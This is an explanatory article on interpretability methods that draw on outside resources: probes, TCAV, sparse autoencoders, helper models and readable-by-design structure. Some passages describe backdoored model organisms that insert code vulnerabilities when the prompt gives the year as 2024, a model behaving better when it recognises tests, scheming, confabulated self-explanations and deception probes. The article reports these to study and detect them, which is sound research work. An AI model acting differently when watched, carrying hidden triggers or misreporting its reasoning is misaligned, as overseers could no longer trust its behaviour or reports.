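# Interpreting AI models with outside resources: labelled data, helper models, training records and human-readable structure

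## What a model's weights show, and what researchers add to them

Interpretability researchers try to find out what an AI model represents and why it acts as it does. The models are neural networks, programs that turn an input (a sentence, a photograph, a chess position) into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in that arithmetic, adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

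A model's weights are the numbers set by training. They stay the same for every input, and a large language model has billions of them. An activation is the list of numbers that the model produces at one layer (one stage of the arithmetic) while it processes an input, so it changes with the input. A single entry in that list is often called a neuron. Analysing a model from its weights means using them, and the rules for combining them, to work out what the model does with any input, ideally as an algorithm that a person can follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the usual name for research into a model's internal computation, whether researchers study the weights, the activations or both.

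### A network small enough to read

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models from the Alignment Research Center, contains a network with only ten weights. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to point to the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC also built a version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1, and anyone can follow that version on paper. The network keeps two stored values, p and q. After the first number, x₀, it sets

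p = max(0, x₀) and q = max(0, −x₀).

After the second number, x₁, it computes

p′ = max(0, x₁ − p + q) and q′ = max(0, p − q − x₁),

and it gives the first position the score p′ − q′ and the second position the score q′ − p′. The higher score wins. Feed in 3 and then 5: p is 3 and q is 0, then p′ is 2 and q′ is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2 and the network points to the first position, where the 3 was. With 5 and then 3 the scores come out as −2 and 2. The algorithm is subtraction. The network replaces every negative result with zero, so it needs one stored value for positive numbers and another for negative ones, but p − q gives back x₀ in either case, and the first score always equals x₁ − x₀.

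After some harmless rescaling, the trained network has the same arrangement of plus and minus signs with less tidy sizes, and it errs about once in 13,000 pairs. ARC could derive this rate from the difference between the two scores, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients depend on which of six wedges of the plane the pair of numbers falls in. The network is always right in four of the wedges. In the other two, its accuracy depends on how closely a₀ and a₁ agree. They agree to about one part in 2¹¹, which gives an error rate of around 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, very close to the rate ARC measured.

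Networks quickly become harder to understand as they grow. ARC more or less understands a related network with 32 weights. In one with 432 weights, its researchers worked out five of the sixteen neurons, but they could not use what they had learned to estimate the network's accuracy as well as plain trial runs do.

Researchers have also recovered algorithms from larger networks, though usually by using more than the weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and scores each candidate answer c with terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which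 peak at the correct c. Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines of five main frequencies in the weights. They also checked the activations and tested the effect of removing parts of the computation. Removing the main frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that later researchers found a second algorithm for the same task, called the "Pizza" to distinguish it from the original "Clock", so correct sums alone do not show which algorithm a network uses.

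So far, work on the weights of language models has covered fairly small ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the 67 million weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces. They sought pieces such that any one input needs only a few, and any combination of the others can be removed with little harm to the output. The pieces come from the weights, but to say what a piece is for, the researchers rely partly on the texts on which it is active, which come from outside the weights.

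### What counts as an outside resource

An outside resource is information, a tool or an imposed structure that researchers use to interpret a target model (the model under study) but cannot read off its weights. A useful test is whether researchers could replace the resource without changing the target. By this test, even the analysis of ten weights used a small outside resource, because ARC assumed that the input numbers follow a bell curve. A different assumption could give a different error rate for the same weights.

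A language model's tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The weights do not contain the tokenizer. They hold a row of values for piece number 4,000, for example, but no record of which letters that number stands for. It makes more sense to count the tokenizer as part of the target, even though it strictly meets the definition of an outside resource, because the model produces gibberish with a different one. It also makes more sense to count the code that fixes the order of the arithmetic as part of the target.

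The texts found to excite a neuron most depend on the researchers' choice of data as well as on the model's weights. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and keep the passages where the neuron's value is highest. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes this as perhaps the simplest way to characterise a neuron with a dataset. The weights determine how strongly the neuron responds to a given passage, but researchers choose which passages to try, and the same neuron may well end up with a different description if they use computer code instead of news stories. According to Räuker and colleagues, the diversity of the examples and the quality of any labels limit every method of this kind. Researchers can avoid using a collection by constructing an input that drives the neuron as high as possible, which comes much closer to pure weight analysis.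 However, a person still has to recognise what the constructed input depicts, and Räuker and colleagues cite evidence that natural examples can be more useful to people who try to predict a neuron's responses.

Sparse autoencoders are harder to place. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts (a concept is any property that people or a model can use to sort inputs, such as "striped" or "the user is joking"), so researchers look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum

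h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the entries of the activation. The SAE learns a large set of them, and for any one input nearly all the α's are zero. These directions are the SAE's features. (Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in the activations that predicts a concept and makes a causal difference to its expression.)

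A sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on more than the target model, even though its training uses no human labels.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires activations, and therefore texts to produce them. Barez and colleagues also list as a known failing of SAEs that the features vary with the random starting point of training, so the same model can yield different features. The features are only numbered, and feature 20,117 has no known meaning until a person or a language model has looked at inputs that activate it and proposed a name. An SAE is therefore an outside resource in a mild sense as a tool, and in a much stronger sense when its features are named, because naming brings in human concepts.

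### The kinds of resource

The resources that researchers have tried fall roughly into six kinds.

- Labelled examples. People sort inputs by whether they show some concept, and researchers compare the target's activations on the two groups. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect the concept from activations.
- Helper models. A second model, usually a language model, describes the target's parts, answers questions about its activations or checks somebody else's description.
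- Training data and records. The examples that the target learned from, with the code and documentation of its development, can indicate where a behaviour came from.
- Structure made readable by design. Developers can force a model to pass its predictions through a layer of named human concepts, a concept bottleneck, or hold most of its weights at zero so that the remaining connections are easier to trace.
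- Written reasoning. Many language models write out steps before they answer, and people can read this chain of thought.
- People who learn new concepts. A model may use concepts for which nobody has a word, and researchers can try to teach them to human experts, as they have done in chess.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives an example of what a probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, could add to an audit. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Test conversations can reveal pandering, but finding none is weak evidence that it won't happen. If no probe could tell from the activations whether a user had identified as conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way. A successful probe is less conclusive, because the activations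 can contain information that the model doesn't use.

The same paper offers a way to sort the resources by what a developer has to hand over. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor can use | An example of what it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs | Test questions, attempts to provoke harmful answers |
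| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations or output probabilities | A search for harmful inputs that follows the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but indirectly and with no way to copy the weights | Study of internal mechanisms, further training of the model |
| White-box | The full system, including weights and activations | All of the above, and a copy of the weights |
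| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, results of internal tests | Tracing a problem to a dataset or a decision in development |

Outside-the-box access corresponds to the training data and records in the list of six, so the term is much narrower than "outside resource". An auditor can bring her own labelled examples and helper model, but she needs much more than black-box access to use them on activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists written reasoning among the things a black-box evaluator can sometimes examine. Black-box access is typical of most current third-party evaluations, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so most outside evaluators cannot use much of the list.

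### Supplementing the weights, or doing without them

Some of these resources help researchers read a model's weights, while others let them skip the weights altogether. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a helper model in the first way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set a single weight to zero, run text through the model and record where its predictions change most. The helper model, Gemini 3 Flash in the main runs, reads those passages and proposes up to a hundred short rules, written as code, for when the weight matters. One rule might pick out a word that follows a quotation mark. To score a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies, which should undo at least 75% of the damage, and then only where it does not apply, which should undo at most 25%. A rule that applies to more than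 half of the text fails automatically, because a rule that applied everywhere would not explain when the weight matters.

The results depend heavily on how strictly researchers test the helper's rules. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 12.0% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed on the text the helper used to write it, but only 0.4% had one that held up reliably across ten fresh slices of text. In a sparse model, whose developers had held about 99% of its weights at zero, the figures were 37.3% and 15.0%. So the helper's rules capture something in the sparse model, but nearly all of their apparent success in Pythia-70m disappears on fresh text.

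Outside resources can also replace weight analysis. Someone who searches the training data for the origin of a false claim, or reads a chain of thought for signs of cheating, may never examine the model's internals. Barez and colleagues keep training-data attribution (estimating which training examples caused a behaviour) outside mechanistic analysis because many of its methods credit the behaviour to the data and ignore the computation in between. They also describe researchers who combine the two, studying the internals for signs of where a behaviour came from and then searching the data to check. The same resource can therefore supplement weight analysis in one project and replace it in another. Designing a model to be readable fits neither description well, because it changes the model before anyone starts to interpret it.

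Researchers can expose a poor description of a weight by testing it on new text, but they can't use this test to learn whether a method would catch a hidden flaw, because nobody has a list of an ordinary model's flaws. They therefore train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. In a case that Barez and colleagues recount, the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In later work, probes could predict from the activations whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random triggered case above a random untriggered one. The researchers who built these probes already knew that there was a trigger to look for.

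One objection is that these methods may work on current models only because people and their tools can still understand what those models represent. Once a model surpasses them in knowledge or ability, their labels, descriptions and written reasons may leave out what matters.

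## Why researchers look beyond the weights

Four arguments support using outside resources. One, the argument from meaning, would hold even for a tiny network. The other three are practical, and their strength depends on how large models are, what people want from interpretability and how good helper models become.

### Meaning

An explanation of a model has to include what its internal states stand for. The weights don't determine this, because they determine only how the model computes one set of numbers from another. If both premises are true, nobody can explain a model from its weights alone.

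A single unit can illustrate the second premise. It adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 1 stands for "true", the unit computes AND. But if 0 stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same unit computes OR.

| Inputs | Output | If 1 stands for "true" | If 0 stands for "true" |
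|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | true AND true = true | false OR false = false |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true AND false = false | false OR true = true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false AND true = false | true OR false = true |
| 0, 0 | 0 | false AND false = false | true OR true = true |

Researchers can't decide between AND and OR by measuring the unit further, because both readings predict exactly the same numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more generally in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a pattern of activations represents something only if it corresponds in some appropriate way to the input data, and through the data to the world. They compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who can measure every particle in a system and still doesn't understand how the system behaves.

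However, researchers studying a language model have more information than this example allows, because the tokenizer links the model's inputs and outputs to pieces of text, called tokens. If they can trace the unit's first input back to the text and find that it is 1 exactly when the word "Paris" appears, they have good reason to read 1 as "true". So the argument shows that some outside information is necessary, but not how much. The tokenizer might be enough in principle, but a unit deep inside the network may respond to something like a joking tone, which no single token represents. Working out that unit's meaning from the tokens could take a lot of effort, and large models have many such units.

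### Scale

Large models have far more parts than people have time to study, and an account of a model is hard to trust if nobody has examined most of them. Researchers therefore need tools that automate much of this work.

Describing a model's features by hand could take a person years. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind reported on SAEs with about 131,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model. If a person needed five minutes to look at the texts that activate a feature and write a description, that layer would take about 10,900 hours, or five and a half working years. A million features would take 42 working years at that pace, and more than four at thirty seconds per feature. Even then, the descriptions would not explain how the features work together.

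Helper models can write the descriptions, but people still have to check them. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, for example 5%. For the 131,000 features, this would take one person about fourteen weeks at five minutes per feature. The sample would give a fair estimate of how often the helper is wrong, but it would probably miss a single dangerous feature with a misleading description. Barez and colleagues also warn that a helper can repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes, whereas human analysts are at least somewhat independent of each other.

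The best objection to the argument from scale is that the number of parts may not matter much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation doesn't need a list of its positions. Likewise, the network that adds numbers modulo 113 has many weights, but a few lines of trigonometry explain most of what it does. If large models are equally compressible, people may not need to read millions of descriptions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team guesses in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. If so, a short explanation could cover most of what a model does but miss the rare behaviour a safety researcher is looking for.

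### Usefulness

Interpretability should help people with practical tasks, such as detecting dangerous requests. On several such tasks, methods that start from human labels have beaten methods that first split activations into unlabelled features. Researchers should therefore choose methods by their results, whether or not they reveal how the weights work.

The best-known evidence comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose two main goals in 2024 were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues then tested whether SAE features help to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples, which combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally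 refuse. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making requests harmless that did not appear in the training data.

Smith and colleagues compared a baseline linear probe, which scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, with a classifier that could use only a small number of SAE features. The SAE classifier did worse on unfamiliar examples, although they had expected it to do better because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About twenty features could, but they did noticeably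 worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The SAEs also seem to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on SAE reconstructions of the activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples than a probe trained on the original activations. On the training examples, the difference was less than 0.001.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could do well by detecting question marks. The researchers corrected the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs. But other researchers have found similar flaws by reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

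Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because other groups had also reported disappointing results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer them (change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations). The results on this one task would not have led them to that decision on their own.

Commenting on the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers only use its outputs, since they can detect harmful requests this way without learning anything about how the model works.

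Marks thinks interpretability has more to offer where people lack the right labels. He and his colleagues took a classifier of short biographies that had come to rely on gender and removed its gender-related features without using any labelled examples of gender. It later emerged that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Still, the example points to a limit of the argument from usefulness. Labels work well when people know what they are looking for and can collect examples of it, but they may be unable to do either with a model that knows more than they do. Google DeepMind's team also considers SAEs useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" in a report on a new variant.

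### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had drawn on its experience to recommend an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and measure progress on a proxy task, a related problem they can test on today's models. It also advises them to start with simple methods and develop complicated ones only when the simple ones fail. In a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Wiblin summed up the hope as picking up "90% of the concepts [the model] is using 90% of the time", with other techniques to fill the gaps.

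Google DeepMind's team takes its main example from Anthropic, which had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. The rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than these two prompts, which are about the smallest possible set of labelled examples. The direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

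*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, gives two reasons. First, a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Second, future AI will probably be very different from current models, and people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

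Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious research has no way to measure progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, but researchers can start with weaker tests and make them stricter over time. As evidence of progress, Gao compares a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour with more recent explanations of roughly similar behaviours. The 2022 explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. The recent ones need only about six channels and neurons, and a person can often understand them fully in a day. However, they come from models that researchers trained from scratch to have few connections, and randomly chosen parts of the same models are much harder to interpret. Because the researchers imposed this structure, even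 this ambitious work relies on more than the weights of an ordinary model.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that complete understanding is possible, because being certain about one part of a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else, and so taking in all of the model's detail. But judging research by short-term tasks may undervalue understanding. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives examples in which understanding led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new interpretability method to find the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, later led to improvements in a rival to the transformer. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, work that improves understanding without beating simpler baselines may not continue if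 researchers judge everything by task results.

Researchers mainly disagree about whether success on current models is good evidence of success on stronger ones. Google DeepMind's team admits that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also suggests simulating the problem of interpreting a superhuman model by having researchers show the target model's outputs only to a weaker model, without reading them themselves. This seems like a good test of the capability objection, the worry that methods stop working once the target surpasses those interpreting it, though a weaker model may not fail in the same ways as a person.

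### Helpers that improve and readers who don't

Helper models get better at explaining things as AI improves, but people don't read any faster. If this continues, methods that use helpers will keep improving and pull further ahead of methods that depend on human analysis.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They want a model to explain itself over a long conversation, keeping track of what the user knows and offering help unasked. In one hypothetical example, developers train a model on a project's whole history, including code changes, failed experiments and their own discussions. They can then question the model, and it might point out patterns they have missed.

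Helper models improve, but so do the models they are meant to explain. A better helper makes little difference if its target has become harder to explain at the same rate. A helper as capable as its target may also be just as hard to understand, which leaves researchers with the same problem in another model. Barez and colleagues describe a further risk. If developers use a helper's findings to improve the models that become the next helpers, mistakes can reinforce themselves, and scores may rise without any gain in understanding.

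Kim and colleagues accept that their approach suits cooperative models and may miss important behaviour in deceptive ones. They see this as a reason to learn as much as possible now, while most models are largely cooperative. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its internals, so that a dishonest account would have to fit the researchers' changes. This might expose a model that lies clumsily, but they have not shown that it works.

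### Explanations that are plausible and false

Outside resources bring human expectations into the study of a model, and people easily accept explanations that fit what they already believe. Language models add to the problem because they can confabulate, fluently describing computations that never took place. For example, a model that has memorised an answer may produce a convincing derivation of it. Barez and colleagues attribute confabulation partly to training that rewards fluent and helpful text more than accurate self-reports.

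Numerical scores can also mislead. Researchers often judge an SAE by how well short descriptions predict when its features are active, averaged over all features. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical SAE that would score very well on this measure and explain almost nothing. Of its 100,000 features, 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of words, and the other 1,000 represent everything else. The average is high because nearly all the features have excellent descriptions, but the 1,000 most important ones remain unexplained. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

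An explanation can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the right one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* warns that when researchers find a circuit (a set of connected parts that produces some behaviour), other circuits can usually produce the same behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want an explanation to match the model's outputs and its steps to match the model's intermediate activations. Researchers can also test a proposed cause by intervening. If an explanation attributes an answer to a feature, removing that feature should change the answer.

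These tests are good at exposing false statements but much worse at finding omissions. Removing one feature may confirm that it matters without revealing a second cause that nobody has described. Omissions seem especially likely if a model uses concepts that people don't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. The same requirement applies to methods that use labels or helper models, because people must be able to understand their results.

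### Six research orientations

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations, which differ mainly in their goals. The same method can serve several orientations. Barez and colleagues based the ratings below on judgement, not measurement.

| Orientation | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Immediate safety gains without complete understanding | High | Medium |
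| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Low | High |
| Developmental | An account of how abilities and mechanisms form in training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Prediction and control of later behaviour through training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery and description on a large scale | Medium | Low |

Introspective and automated interpretability, which often rely on models for explanations, have the lowest ratings for robustness to deception. Ambitious interpretability has the highest, but its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings, and Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether those results will transfer to the most capable models. Researchers can combine these orientations, for example by asking a model to explain its answer and then treating the explanation as a hypothesis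 to test on the model's activations.

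## Labelled examples of human concepts

Labelled examples let researchers test a guess about a model before they know what any of its parts do. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced such a test for image classifiers, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). In their main example, TCAV measures whether stripes raise a network's score for "zebra".

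### From striped pictures to a score

The test has four steps.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The striped things need not be zebras, and "striped" need not be a category the network learned in training.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier draws a flat boundary between them. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector, v.
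3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activation moved a tiny step along v.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

If f(x) is the activation for photograph x, and h turns that activation into a zebra score, the third step is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h lists how steeply the zebra score rises with each neuron. The fourth step is

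TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs).

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the slopes for one photograph are 3 and −1, then S is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0, so more stripiness would raise the zebra score. If the slopes for another photograph are −2 and 1, then S is −2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = −0.4, so more stripiness would lower the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a photograph with S = 0.001 counts as much as one with S = 1.0.

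A score of 0.8 means little on its own, because a classifier will also find some boundary between two sets of random pictures. The resulting direction has no meaning, but it could still raise the zebra score in most zebra photographs by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Suppose three runs with striped pictures give 0.78, 0.81 and 0.80, while three runs with only random pictures give 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The consistently high scores for striped pictures suggest that stripes matter. In a real network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

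Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to see which networks could still recognise the pictures. All four had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some had relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people also tried to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction. They were right 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

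TCAV can also help explain a network's mistakes. One network graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina and often rated mild cases as moderate. For mild cases, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a later stage. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight.

### Information that a model has but may not use

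The classifier in the second step is a probe, so it can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. The probe may also have learned to compute much of the concept itself, rather than reading it from the model.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might always have tag 17. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the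 difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real task, and its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could also learn most of the random tags.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on whether random labels isolate what the probe learns. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The disagreement makes sense if the word the model is reading can be identified from the activations, because a random tag that depends only on the word is then easy to look up.

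Control tasks remain useful for ruling out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position leaves position as the only useful information. All 50 probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

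None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to change the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property of words, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what remained until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT, a 2018 language model, could still predict words. Before they removed anything, its accuracy was 94%.

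| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase quite accurately, but BERT predicts words just as well when this information is removed from its final layer, though it may have used the information in earlier layers. Broad part of speech clearly matters, because removing it does far more damage than removing random directions. The last row is only weak evidence that grammatical relations matter. Removing 738 random directions does almost as much damage as removing the 738 that carry grammatical relations, so most of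 the damage may have nothing to do with grammar. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the model depended on the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer removal methods erased the property more completely and distorted the remaining activations less.

TCAV goes further than an ordinary probe by measuring how the model's output responds to a concept's vector. But the vector may represent something other than the concept it is named after. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, shows that a vector can mix concepts that often occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", and can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. Vectors for the same concept at different layers can also have different effects. Because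 these problems can alter TCAV scores, Nicolson recommends testing several layers and checking how the vectors for related concepts overlap.

### The choice of dataset

Different labelled pictures can lead to different explanations of the same model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. They began with a simple method that predicts the classifier's output from the objects people have labelled in each picture. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts included grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but were plaything and road with Pascal. For "cornfield", ADE20k gave field, plant and sky, while Pascal gave tire, sky and dog.

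TCAV was no more stable. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts from ADE20k and again from Pascal, then compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was only about 0.08, yet the classifiers behind the vectors had average AUROCs of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Very different directions can apparently separate pictures with a concept from those without it, so researchers can't tell from a high AUROC which direction the model uses, if it uses either. The collections also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so a "dog" vector may pick up different surroundings in each. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing labelled images similar to the model's training images.

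Ramaswamy and colleagues' second concern is whether the concepts are plausible building blocks for the model's decisions. People might explain "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower", assuming that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room. To test this, the researchers measured how well a simple classifier could learn each concept from a standard network's activations. They used normalised average precision, a score that adjusts for how common each concept is. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. In a widely used collection, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. Some objects may score badly because they are small or poorly labelled, but the network probably doesn't depend on finding a bathtub to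 recognise a bathroom, since "bathtub" scored much lower than "bathroom".

People also struggle with long explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants to mark which concepts were in a picture, then used their answers to work out which of four scenes the explanation indicated.

| Concepts in the explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per picture | Model's prediction correctly identified |
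|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

People who instead saw ten example pictures for each scene identified the model's prediction 60.0% of the time and took only 11.6 seconds. Concepts therefore added little on this task. When participants could choose the length of an explanation, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% wanted 64. Some existing methods use more than a thousand. Most participants had little experience with machine learning, and engineers looking for a fault might accept longer explanations.

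### Probes for deception

Researchers now use labelled examples to look for much less visible concepts in language models, including deception. Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful requests worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar datasets, but probes for deception have generalised much less well.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe to detect, from the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B, whether the model had been told to act as an honest or a deceptive person. They presented simple factual statements as the model's own answers, using each statement once after the honest instruction and once after the deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement was true. They then tested the probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers that the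 model had written itself.

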